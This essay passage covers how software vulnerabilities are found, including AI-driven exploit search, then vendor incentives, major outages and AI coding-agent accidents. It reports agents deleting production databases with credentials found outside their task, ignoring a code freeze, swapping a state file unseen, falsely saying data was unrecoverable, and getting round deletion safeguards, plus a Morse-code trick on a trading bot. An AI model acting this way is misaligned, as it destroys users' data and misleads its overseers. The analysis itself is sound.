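Users report ordinary faults fastest just after a release, then report fewer over time. If vulnerabilities followed the same pattern, new software would be easiest to attack in its first weeks, before anyone had fixed the ones that are easiest to find.

Clark, Frei and colleagues, in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), studied when exploitable vulnerabilities became public in 700 releases of 38 popular products, including Windows, Firefox and several kinds of server software. In 431 of the releases (62%), the first vulnerability took longer to appear after release than the second took to appear after the first. The median wait for the first was 110 days. The median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54, and it rose to 1.8 for major releases. They call the quiet period before the first vulnerability a honeymoon.

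If vulnerabilities were found at a constant rate, the first wait would be longer than the second in only half of the releases. If attackers found the easy ones quickly and then slowed down, it would be longer in fewer than half. With 700 releases, 62% is far more than chance would produce if the releases were independent, but they are not entirely independent because successive versions of a product share much of their code.

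In 77% of cases, the first vulnerability found in a release also affected earlier versions, where it had escaped notice. Clark and colleagues think the honeymoon depends mainly on how well attackers know the system. Attackers have to learn how a program works before they can find its weak points, and they can reuse what they learn. Consistent with this, the ratio between the two waits was almost twice as high when the first vulnerability was in new code, which attackers had not had time to study.

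People found 28 vulnerabilities in Windows XP in its first year, but 119 in a single year about six years after its release.

Clark and colleagues mention other possible causes. Someone who has built a tool to find one vulnerability can use it to find the next, and news of the first discovery may attract more attackers. The delay before publication might also contribute, because researchers often give a vendor time to prepare a repair before they announce a vulnerability. If the repair takes two months, nobody will announce a newly found vulnerability in the first two months after a release, but the second announcement may come only days after the first. The wait for the first announcement would then be longer than the wait for the second, even if attackers had learned nothing in the meantime.

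The honeymoon effect is compatible with the decline that Ozment and Schechter found. Clark and colleagues looked at the first few vulnerabilities after each release, while Ozment and Schechter followed the same code for years. Attackers may find vulnerabilities faster as they learn a system, then slow down once they have found most of the ones their methods can find.

The studies of whole products are harder to reconcile. Shi and colleagues conclude that OpenBSD and Firefox became more secure, while Alexopoulos and colleagues see no evidence that programmers were introducing fewer vulnerabilities, in a sample that also includes Firefox. Both could be right if repairs were slowly removing vulnerabilities from old code while new code contained as many as before. But a low rate of discovery could also mean that people had found only what their methods could detect. To tell the difference, researchers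 would have to search with much stronger methods and see what they found.

### AI search in 2026

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and gave access only to selected organizations. It found the OpenBSD and FFmpeg faults, among others.

Carlini and colleagues, who ran the search at Anthropic, put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies of the model at once, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most promising. Each copy read the code, guessed where a vulnerability might be, and ran the program to check. Another copy then judged whether the finding was real and important.

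A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up the 27-year-old fault and several dozen other findings. The run that found the old fault cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

Attackers would also need less skill. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to look overnight for a way to run their own code on someone else's machine, and had a complete, working attack in the morning. Mythos Preview also turned a set of known Firefox vulnerabilities into working attacks 181 times, while an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts.

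Defenders gained as well. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Firefox's developers fixed 20 to 30 security faults a month during 2025, and 423 in April 2026. Mythos Preview found 271 of these for a single release. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 high severity, though most faults with this rating would not be enough on their own to let an attacker take over the browser. Of the faults Mozilla has described, one was 15 years old and another 20.

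The number of repairs in Firefox rose more than tenfold when the search became stronger, so the low, steady rate of 2025 did not mean that few vulnerabilities were left. This is a reason not to treat a falling rate of reports, in OpenBSD or anywhere else, as proof that vulnerabilities are running out.

The supply of faults might still run out under the new kind of search. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, said that the defects are finite and that defenders can "finally find them all". Mozilla had also seen no fault beyond the reach of an elite human researcher. This is encouraging because it suggests that the model was working faster through a supply that people could already reach. But two weeks later, Mozilla's engineers wrote that they had not yet reached the end of the supply. They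 also planned to have AI models check each code change as it came in, which could help with the new vulnerabilities that programmers keep adding.

Anderson's example can show why cheaper search might help attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose AI gives both Paddy and Brian a thousand times as many hours, and Brian repairs every fault as soon as he finds it. With ten billion hours a year, Brian finds any given fault after about five weeks on average. After *t* years, the number of faults left is

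1,000,000 × exp(−10*t*).

Paddy now has a million hours a year. He finds about 100 faults in the first year, up from one. By the end of that year, however, only about 45 of the million faults remain, and he has less than a 1% chance of finding even one in the second year. Brian benefits more from the same increase because he started with many more hours. He can now search long enough to find nearly every fault, which leaves few for Paddy to find.

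Similarly, Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as they think fuzzers did, but warn that attackers may have the advantage for a time. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* also predicts that the short term will be more dangerous and that defenders will have the advantage later.

The forecast depends on defenders being able to repair what they find. In the calculation, Brian has to repair nearly a million faults in a year. In the real Firefox effort, more than 100 people contributed code. When Carlini and colleagues published their results, developers had fully patched less than 1% of the vulnerabilities the model had found, partly because human experts were checking the most serious reports first to avoid swamping the people who maintain the software. Anderson foresaw this difficulty in 2001, joking that Brian would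 send Microsoft so many reports that the company would start to filter out his messages. For decades, finding vulnerabilities was the slow part of the work, but repairing them may be slower now that AI does the searching.

Schneier on Security points out that many systems cannot take updates, and that many others could but never get them. A published repair can make these systems less safe, because it shows attackers where to look, and Mythos Preview can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. Anthropic could not give defenders much of a head start either by restricting access to its model. By May, the UK's AI Security Institute had judged OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already on general sale, to be comparable, and the company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller and cheaper models.

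Defenders do not always have to find each fault before attackers do. Security researchers had several times broken out of Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that confines code from a web page, by tampering with the templates from which the browser's more privileged code builds its objects. Rather than repair each hole separately, Mozilla changed the design so that nobody could alter the templates by default. When its engineers later read the logs of the AI search, they saw that the models had tried this route repeatedly and failed. Anderson had suggested that one repair might deal with many faults in this way. Such a repair also protects against faults that neither side has found.

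## How reliable software has been under the same commercial incentives

Anderson's example of Paddy and Brian shows how little effort an attacker needs, but the same 2001 paper argues that perverse incentives are at least as much to blame for insecure software as technical difficulties. This is the strongest reply to the objection that security is the wrong precedent for accidents by AI agents, because bad incentives can do harm without an attacker.

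### Cash machines and who pays

Anderson's leading example is cash machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks suffered much less fraud and spent less on security than the European banks, but they spent the money more effectively.

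Anderson and Moore suggest in *Information Security Economics* that moral hazard, the tendency of people to grow careless when somebody else bears the consequences of their mistakes, led to an epidemic of fraud at British banks. Bank staff knew that nobody would take customers' complaints seriously, so they became lazy.

A rough inequality captures the choice facing a bank or a software vendor. The company will pay for a safeguard if

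*C* < *sL* + *R*.

*C* is the cost of the safeguard, and *L* is the total loss it is expected to prevent, whoever would suffer it. The company would have to pay a share *s* of that loss. *R* is the revenue the company would lose because customers noticed the failures and went elsewhere. For cash machine fraud, *s* was close to 1 in the United States and close to 0 in Britain.

The countries may have differed in other ways, but the case is still good evidence that incentives affect security, because there were thieves in both. For the same reason, it cannot show what bad incentives do when nobody is trying to exploit the faults. Ordinary software failures can show this, if vendors also escape most of the cost of those failures.

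### The same terms for crashes and breaches

Anderson's account of why vendors neglect security applies just as well to bugs. Software is expensive to write and almost free to copy. It often becomes more valuable as more people use it, and customers find it costly to switch. Such markets tend to produce one dominant company, so vendors hurry to become that company. Anderson sums up their attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" and considers it perfectly rational in many markets.

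Vendors also left their customers to bear the cost of poor quality in general. Anderson cites Andrew Odlyzko's observation that the support costs Microsoft pushed onto its users greatly exceeded its revenue, as did the value of the time users spent waiting for their PCs to start up and shut down.

A lawsuit shows that vendors limit their liability for accidents as well as for breaches. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and Delta Air Lines estimated its losses at $500 million. According to Fortune's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024), a lawyer for CrowdStrike replied that the company's liability should be less than $10 million. If both figures were right, *s* would be below 2%.

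CrowdStrike's defense rests on its contract with Delta, which limits each side's liability and excludes indirect and consequential damages, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. Delta has tried to avoid these terms by alleging gross negligence. A Georgia judge has allowed Delta to try to prove that claim, according to KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*.

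Insurance covers little of the remaining loss. Gorelick (2024) reports estimates that the vast majority of the damage from the CrowdStrike outage would be uninsured. Most policies against computer failures pay nothing for the first 8 to 12 hours, so they help little in a short outage. Coyer and Alafriz (2025), in *AWS Outage Shows Vendor Dependency Risks*, add that smaller firms have little power to negotiate better terms with the dominant cloud companies.

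Some customers do recover their money. According to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*, an insurer told a court that other parties had already fully compensated United Airlines for its losses from the CrowdStrike outage. The insurer had an incentive to say this because it was trying to avoid paying United's claim.

Vendors have generally paid about as little for accidents as for breaches. If liability alone determined reliability and security, software should be about as unreliable as it is insecure.

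### Deaths and daily use

Many people once expected software to be dangerously unreliable, and Hoare recalls dire warnings about programs that control aircraft, weapons, health equipment and nuclear power stations. He cites an analysis by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie of several thousand deaths that could reliably be attributed to dependence on computers. Software errors explained only about ten of them, mostly in a couple of incidents in which cancer patients received the wrong dose of radiation.

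In 2012, the computer scientist John Regehr revisited the question in a blog post with the same title as Hoare's paper. As far as Regehr knew, the number of deaths was still not hugely larger than ten. Some critical systems had grown at least a hundredfold since 1996, yet most people could use a computer all day without much trouble. But Regehr called security the Achilles' heel of software and thought the industry was remarkably bad at building systems that could resist intruders even minimally.

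If Regehr is right, the same industry made software that was fairly reliable and very insecure. This favors the objection, because bad liability terms alone would have made software unreliable as well as insecure.

But the count of deaths is uncertain. One of Regehr's readers thought medical scanner mishaps alone must kill more than 100 people a year, but gave no source. The total also depends heavily on what counts as a cause. Six entries from 1995 to 2003 in a list by eWeek add up to 397 deaths, 384 of them in two plane crashes. Software was at most part of the cause of each crash. In one, a software problem had impaired a radar that could have prevented the crash. In the other, a jury held the maker of the flight-management system 17% responsible. The other four entries add up to 13 deaths.

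Hospitals may also fail to record many accidents. A 2018 Gresham College lecture on computer-related harm in health care gives the official British figure of 10,800 events a year, from all causes, that kill or seriously harm patients. The lecturers believe the true number is higher. Because the total is uncertain, it is hard to know how many of these patients were harmed because of software.

Deaths are a poor measure of what commercial incentives produce, because the software most likely to kill people, such as aircraft controls, is subject to safety regulation and is tested far more than ordinary products. Another of Regehr's readers proposed counting the money lost instead, and by that measure the record of accidents looks much worse.

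### Large failures without an attacker

CrowdStrike's Falcon program monitors customers' computers for attacks. An update to Falcon on 19 July 2024 crashed more than 8 million machines, and Delta canceled about 7,000 flights, according to Claims Journal's *Delta Must Face Passenger Lawsuit Over Massive CrowdStrike Outage* (2025).

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a template that the company added in February 2024 to detect a new kind of attack. The template had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied values for only 20. During testing and the first months of use, the 21st field always contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so Falcon never needed the missing value. The July update was the first to look for something specific in that field. When Falcon tried to read a 21st value, it went past the end of its list into other memory and crashed Windows.

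CrowdStrike checked updates with a separate program, but that program was also written on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values, so it approved the update. The company did not release such updates in stages, which would have let it halt the release when it saw the first few machines crash.

Five months of ordinary use did not expose this fault. Unlike the 27-year-old fault in OpenBSD, it did harm without any attacker, as soon as the company used its own program in a new way. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) reports that attackers could not have exploited it, and that an outside review confirmed this.

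In October 2025, an accident of timing disrupted Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to a large part of the internet. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the sequence of events. Other programs find a database service called DynamoDB through its entry in the internet's address book. One program writes plans for what the entry should contain, and three others install them. The three work independently so that if one fails, the others can continue. Before installing a plan, each checks once that the plan is newer than the one already in place.

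On 19 October, one installer ran unusually slowly. While it was working, another installed a much newer plan. The slow installer had made its check long before, so it replaced the new plan with its old one. The faster installer then began its routine cleanup of outdated plans and deleted the one that had just come into use. This left DynamoDB's entry empty, and the automatic system could not repair it.

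Engineers restored the entry in just over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted more than 14 hours. While the database was unreachable, the program that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. It then had so many servers to reconnect to that attempts timed out before it could finish, and the retries added to the backlog. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this, so its engineers had to work one out.

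Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* estimates that the outage cost US companies between $500 million and $650 million. It affected around 70,000 organizations, according to Insurance Business' *Amazon Web Services outage losses could reach $581M*.

Microsoft and Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, also had large outages in late 2025. Microsoft had controls that should have caught the mistake behind its outage, but a software bug reportedly made them fail, according to Actuarial Review. At Cloudflare, an error in a database query doubled the size of a configuration file. The file exceeded a fixed limit and crashed the software that routes traffic, according to ThousandEyes. Cloudflare had another outage less than three weeks later.

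Attackers contributed indirectly to two of these accidents, though they caused none of them. Falcon runs deep inside Windows and loads early so that it can catch malware that starts before ordinary programs. CrowdStrike updates it frequently because attackers keep changing their methods. The Cloudflare file belonged to a feature for managing bots, the automated visitors that websites often want to keep out. Without malware and hostile visitors, companies would have had less reason to install such software in places where one fault could do so much damage. Some of the damage from accidents is therefore an indirect result of insecurity.

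### The trend in outages

A few spectacular failures cannot show whether reliability is improving. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports on surveys by the Uptime Institute, which studies data centers. In 2020, 74% of operators reported an outage with a noticeable impact in the previous three years. That share fell every year, to 50% in 2025. Most of the drop came before 2023, and since then the share has fallen by only two or three percentage points a year.

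The worst outages have not become rarer recently. About one operator in 20 reported a serious or severe outage in 2025, almost the same as the year before. The cost of outages has risen slowly. In the 2025 survey, 57% of respondents said their latest major outage cost more than $100,000, and 20% put the cost above $1 million.

Power failures caused 45% of the most recent outages with a noticeable impact, so the figures are only partly about software. Donnellan and colleagues also asked about major outages that began in computer systems or software, and let respondents choose up to three common causes. The most common answers were faults in software or firmware (the software built into hardware), chosen by 53%, and mistakes in configuration or in managing changes, chosen by 51%. Only 15% chose an attack or other security problem.

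Of the operators who had suffered an outage with a noticeable impact, 87% believed that better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it. This is what one would expect if operators knew how to prevent outages but had weak incentives to do so. However, it is much easier to see what would have prevented an outage after it happens than to know in advance which precautions will matter.

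The falling outage rate therefore modestly supports the view that systems grow more reliable under commercial pressure. Some of the improvement probably came from better electrical equipment, and some from software that moves work to another site when one fails. Such software can protect users without making any single program less faulty, like the checking programs in Hoare's telephone exchanges.

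### The costliest accident and the costliest attack

Donnellan and colleagues also list ten major outages of 2025. Seven were accidents, including two fires and a cooling failure, and three were ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a company's systems and demand money. Published cost estimates for two of the attacks, on the carmaker Jaguar and the retailer Marks & Spencer, can be compared with those for the large accidents.

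| Event | Cause | Length of disruption | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Accident | Days | $5.4 billion, for Fortune 500 companies except Microsoft |
| AWS, 2025 | Accident | More than 14 hours | $500–650 million, for US companies |
| Jaguar, 2025 | Attack | Five weeks | £1.9 billion |
| Marks & Spencer, 2025 | Attack | 46 days without online sales | £300 million in lost sales |

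The CrowdStrike figure, from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500*, covers only Fortune 500 companies, yet it is about twice the estimate of roughly $2.5 billion for Jaguar. The NotPetya malware attack, which spread around the world in 2017, cost more than either, at about $10 billion by the usual estimate. These comparisons are rough because the estimates count different kinds of loss, but the worst accident and the worst attack seem to have caused losses of the same order of magnitude.

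The losses were distributed very differently. Spread over the whole Fortune 500, $5.4 billion comes to about $11 million per company. Ten days after the update, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were online again. The attack on Jaguar did most of its damage to one company and its suppliers, and stopped production for five weeks. Ransomware attackers want the disruption to last until the victim pays, whereas after an accident the vendor and its customers all want to end it quickly.

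The comparison also leaves out much of the harm that attackers do. Donnellan and colleagues generally count a breach only if it completely interrupts a service, so their figures would not include the quiet copying of a customer database. Attacks may well cost more than accidents in total, even though the largest single events are similar in size.

Regehr's contrast therefore holds better for daily use than for disasters. Software mostly works from day to day, even though vendors' contracts give them little legal reason to make it work. But accidents without an attacker can still cost billions.

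### Attackers or visibility

Attackers are an obvious explanation for why software works well most days but remains insecure. They increase *L* in the inequality, because a fault that ordinary users never trigger causes no loss until someone goes looking for it. A company can safely ignore such a fault only if nobody does.

Another explanation is that customers notice crashes but cannot see vulnerabilities, so *R* is much larger for crashes. A vendor whose program crashes every day will lose customers even if its contract protects it from lawsuits. If so, vendors have had similar liability for crashes and breaches but much stronger commercial reasons to prevent crashes.

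Anderson borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof to show what happens when buyers cannot judge quality. In the example, a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who think they have an even chance of getting a good car will pay $2,000. At that price, nobody will sell a good car. Buyers realize that only bad cars are on offer, and the price falls to $1,000.

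Security software has the same problem, because a customer who cannot tell a good product from a bad one might as well buy the cheaper one. Anderson and Moore think the market for software security can be even worse than the used-car market, since the vendor may not know how secure its own product is. Reliability is easier to judge, because someone who has used a program for a month knows roughly how often it crashes, but not whether it contains a 15-year-old vulnerability.

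If attackers are responsible for the gap, accidents by AI agents that don't involve attackers should become rarer, much as crashes did. If visibility is responsible, only the accidents that customers can see should become rarer. Customers would quickly notice an agent that deleted their database, but perhaps not one that occasionally entered a wrong figure in their accounts.

Separating the explanations would require changing the number of attackers without changing what customers can see, or the reverse. Windows XP comes close to the first case. Customers could see its vulnerabilities no better in later years than at its release, yet people found far more of them in one later year than in the first, presumably because more people were searching and they knew the system better. So the trouble that hidden faults cause depends on the people looking for them, even when buyers remain equally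 ignorant.

Public disclosure makes vulnerabilities more visible while attackers remain active. Anderson and Moore describe research by Arora and colleagues, who found that vendors fixed publicly disclosed vulnerabilities faster. Attacks increased at first, but the number of reported vulnerabilities later fell. Arora and colleagues also found that competition between vendors often sped up repairs more than the threat of disclosure did. These findings support the second explanation, since vendors responded to pressure that attackers alone had not put on them. However, disclosure also gives attackers new information, so it doesn't isolate the effect of visibility.

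A better test would be to give buyers a trustworthy measure of security before they choose a product. Official certificates were supposed to do this. But under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating products, the vendor usually chooses and pays the evaluator, so vendors look for the most lenient one. Private certificates can be even less useful. Anderson and Moore cite a study by Edelman in which about 3% of all websites were malicious, compared with 8% of the sites one large company had certified.

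Market prices might inform buyers about security better than certificates do. Rainer Böhme proposed pairs of tradable contracts, one paying out if somebody finds a vulnerability in a program by a certain date and the other if nobody does. Buyers could see from the prices how secure traders expected each program to be. If buyers could compare these prices and software stayed as insecure as before, that would be good evidence that attackers were the main problem. If vendors whose programs traders rated as insecure lost customers and improved their products, the better explanation would be that buyers hadn't been able to see how secure software was.

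Studying accidental failures that customers cannot see would also help. Researchers could check by hand a large sample of output from accounting or medical software that has prompted few complaints. If visibility matters most, they should find that vendors have neglected silent errors about as badly as vulnerabilities. If attackers matter most, silent errors should be fairly rare, or at least not much more common than errors that customers notice.

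The CrowdStrike accident is a small piece of evidence of this kind. Before July 2024, the company had left two weaknesses in place that were as hidden from customers as any security vulnerability. Its Falcon software lacked a check on the length of a list, and it released some updates to everyone at once. Customers had no easy way of knowing either fact. After the crash, CrowdStrike wrote the missing check within six days and had introduced staged releases by early August, although its contracts had not changed and no attacker had threatened to use the fault. But people around the world had seen the result, and customers could now ask about these precautions.

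A single case cannot settle the question, and a company would presumably repair such a fault after a disaster under either explanation. But the case suggests that making software reliable involves both reducing everyday failures and preventing rare, very large ones. Vendors have had good reason to reduce everyday failures because customers can see how often they happen. Customers cannot see the risk of a very large failure until one happens, so vendors have less reason to prevent it, just as they have less reason to remove a vulnerability. Anderson's argument about incentives could therefore apply to accidents of this kind by AI agents, even if nobody ever attacks the agents.

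## How an AI agent causes damage without an attacker

The CrowdStrike and AWS accidents began with faults in code. An AI agent can do similar damage while every program around it works as designed, by sending a valid command that nobody wanted. In the best-documented case, an agent deleted a small company's database in April 2026.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. Its founder, Jer Crane, gave his account of the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Railway, which hosted the database, gave its account in Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

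According to Crane, on Friday 24 April an agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the service where engineers try out changes. The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It found that some login details did not match. A conventional program would probably have stopped with an error message, but the agent tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume that PocketOS rented from Railway. It later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked.

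To delete the volume, the agent needed an access token, a string of characters that programs use as a password. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web addresses, and did not know that it also gave permission to delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single command with the token and the volume's identifier. Railway's API, the interface through which programs give it commands, did not require confirmation. Within nine seconds PocketOS had lost its production database, the live one its customers were using. The command also deleted the volume's backups, because Railway kept them on the same volume.

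Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, and that the API carried out the command at once, with no way to undo it. Only Crane reports the staging task, the credential mismatch, the unrelated file, the nine seconds and the agent's explanation of what it had done. Railway could see the command arrive, but presumably not what the agent had been doing on Crane's side.

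Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already get tokens limited to one project, or to one environment within it, but admitted that the easiest way to get a token gave it far more access than the job required.

They also differ on the backups. The newest one Crane could find was three months old. PocketOS restored it, but on Saturday morning people were arriving to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the weekend helping them rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the rest of the data. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site for all its customers, and Abdelwahab reports that it recovered all the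 data.

Crane mostly blamed Railway and Cursor, but conceded in PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) that PocketOS had made a mistake by keeping a production key on its computer. The accident happened only because several weaknesses were present at once. PocketOS would have kept its data if the agent had checked its guess, if the token's permissions had been narrower, or if the API had delayed the deletion, as Railway's website already did.

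### Three more deletions

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, an online coding platform. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission. By Lemkin's account, the agent got an empty result from a database query and then ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, which Replit's system did not enforce, and the agent was working on the live database instead of a test copy.

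DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses, lost its infrastructure in February 2026. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a second website. He managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure according to a "state file" that records what already exists. Grigorev had just changed computers and left this file on the old one, so Terraform treated the infrastructure as nonexistent and began to build it all again.

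Grigorev noticed, stopped the process and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied the old state file across so that the agent could compare the two sets of servers. The agent replaced the new state file with the old one without his noticing. It then said that the cleaner option was to have Terraform remove everything Terraform had created. This sounded logical to Grigorev, so he let the agent continue. But the old state file described the real course platform, so Terraform destroyed that platform, including a database with two and a half years of students' work.

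Grigorev had not turned on protection against deletion, and he had let the agent run Terraform without reviewing its plans himself. The agent had earlier advised him to keep the two websites' infrastructure separate, which would have limited the damage. He overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*, published on 6 November 2026, reports that William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes, and that Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, points out that nobody has disclosed which model Baude was using or how it reached his files, so the exact cause is unknown. Whatever the cause, Claude had permission to delete files it had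 no reason to touch for this task.

All four owners had reason to think at first that their data had gone for good. All four got them back.

| Case | Why the data seemed lost | Where a copy survived |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The newest backup in sight was three months old | Railway's disaster backups at another site |
| Replit | The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work | Replit's rollback, which did work |
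| DataTalks.Club | All snapshots had vanished from Grigorev's account | A snapshot visible only to AWS, restored after 24 hours |
| Baude | The agent wrote that nobody could restore the files | Dropbox's history of earlier versions |

PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026) reports the agent's warning to Baude. Like the warning to Lemkin, it was wrong. An agent that has just misjudged a command's effects may be no better at judging whether someone can reverse them.

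### How many such accidents there are

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a paper from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organization in London, is the most systematic count of misbehavior by agents. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs examined more than 183,000 records of conversations with AI systems that people had posted on X, and found 698 "scheming-related incidents" between October 2025 and March 2026.

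Shaffer Shane and colleagues define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of the developer or user. They call an incident scheming-related if it has only one of these two features, secrecy or conflicting goals, so a single action against the user's wishes can count even if the agent hid nothing. Their cases include coding agents that got around safeguards against deleting files and destroyed important ones, which is close to what happened at PocketOS. Their total is not a count of accidents, though, because it also includes lies that may have done no damage.

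The researchers searched for posts that used words about both AI and scheming and included a screenshot or a link to a shared conversation. They scored the posts for evidence of scheming on a scale up to nine, kept those with at least five points and merged reports of the same event. The 698 incidents amount to about 0.4% of the conversations, but this share doesn't measure how often agents misbehave, because the search selected conversations in which someone already suspected trouble.

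The trend is more informative. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject probably does not explain the whole increase. Growing use might explain it, because if people gave agents five times as much work in March as in October, the number of incidents per task would hardly have changed. The rise continued after March. According to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), the Loss of Control Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June.

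A search of X misses everyone who does not post there. Companies have reasons to keep quiet about an agent that destroyed their data, and may dispute that the agent was responsible. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, describes such a dispute at Amazon. Internal documents seen by journalists originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of outages, but someone removed the reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that the cause was user error. It also blames user error for an AWS outage in December 2025, which reportedly followed changes by its own coding agent, Kiro.

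Databases built from news reports have different gaps. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that journalists prefer stories that are new, emotional or deadly, so these databases rarely include technical mishaps. According to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and its editor put 11 of them under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. At least six of the 11 involved an attacker or a fraudster. In one, a user reportedly wrote a command in Morse code to make a trading bot hand over $200,000 in tokens. Only a few resemble the PocketOS accident. In one of these, an agent reportedly tried to delete a Meta safety researcher's emails despite orders to stop.

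Atherton warns against reading these groups as frequencies, since they partly depend on what the editor chose to research. The same caution applies to the tracker in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). It uses language models to sort the reports in this database, so it also misses any accident missing from the database.

Details can also change when an incident is recorded in a database. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes a 30-hour outage. Crane wrote instead that Railway had gone 30 hours without saying whether it could recover the data.

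Nolan cites a finding by CodeRabbit, which sells code review, that AI-written code had 1.7 times as many issues as human-written code. This is a reason to investigate further, but CodeRabbit has a commercial interest in the result, and the figure counts issues in code rather than accidents.

These sources show that accidents like the one at PocketOS are not isolated. None reports how often agents fail per hour or per task, the measure engineers used to show that ordinary software was growing more reliable. Until someone publishes such a rate, a rising count of accidents is compatible with agents getting safer.

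### What agent accidents have in common with bugs

The triggers were ordinary events: a password did not match, a query came back empty, someone changed laptops, and a professor wanted new page numbers. Triggering the 27-year-old fault in OpenBSD required a message that normal software would never send, whereas these situations could arise on any working day. Ordinary use should therefore reveal how agents mishandle them.

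Nobody chose the situations because they could do harm, either. The credential mismatch at PocketOS arose by chance, whereas an attacker who knew what it could lead to would create such mismatches on purpose. This supports the objection that the record of software security is the wrong precedent.

But the agent was searching for a way to finish its task. Crane's token had been harmless as long as people used it only to change web addresses. In Hoare's explanation of reliable software, users normally take only a few paths through a system, and the token's excessive permissions lay off those paths. The agent left them as soon as it met an obstacle. Most such detours will presumably be harmless, since the agent was not looking for a way to do harm, but they take agents into parts of a system that years of human use have never tested. Some agents searching for a way to finish a task have even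 broken into other organizations' systems.

The victims noticed the deletions quickly. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, Grigorev saw that the course website was down, and Baude found out after lunch. A deletion resembles a crash in this respect, and vendors have had good commercial reasons to prevent crashes.

Mistakes that are harder to notice are less likely to reach the news or the incident databases. David Loker of CodeRabbit told Nolan about an AI assistant that wrote valid-looking code based on false assumptions about the company's system. Releasing the code would have brought down the production database. Lemkin also complained that the Replit agent had filled a database with invented people.

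The two are harder to compare on reversibility. When a program crashes, the user can usually restart it and find most of the stored data intact. A deletion is reversible only if a copy survives somewhere the agent cannot reach, and that can depend on technicalities. In the Railway support thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased a database's tables asked for the same rescue as PocketOS. The customer was told that the cases were very different, because Railway's safeguard covers the deletion of a whole volume. In Subham's *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*, another customer learned that a deletion made on Railway's website could be reversed for 48 hours, while the same deletion made by typed command was immediate and permanent. That answer may predate Railway's changes after the PocketOS accident.

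The four recoveries are poor evidence about how many deletions are reversible, because they depended on what Railway, Replit, AWS and Dropbox happened to keep.

### Where agents differ from ordinary programs

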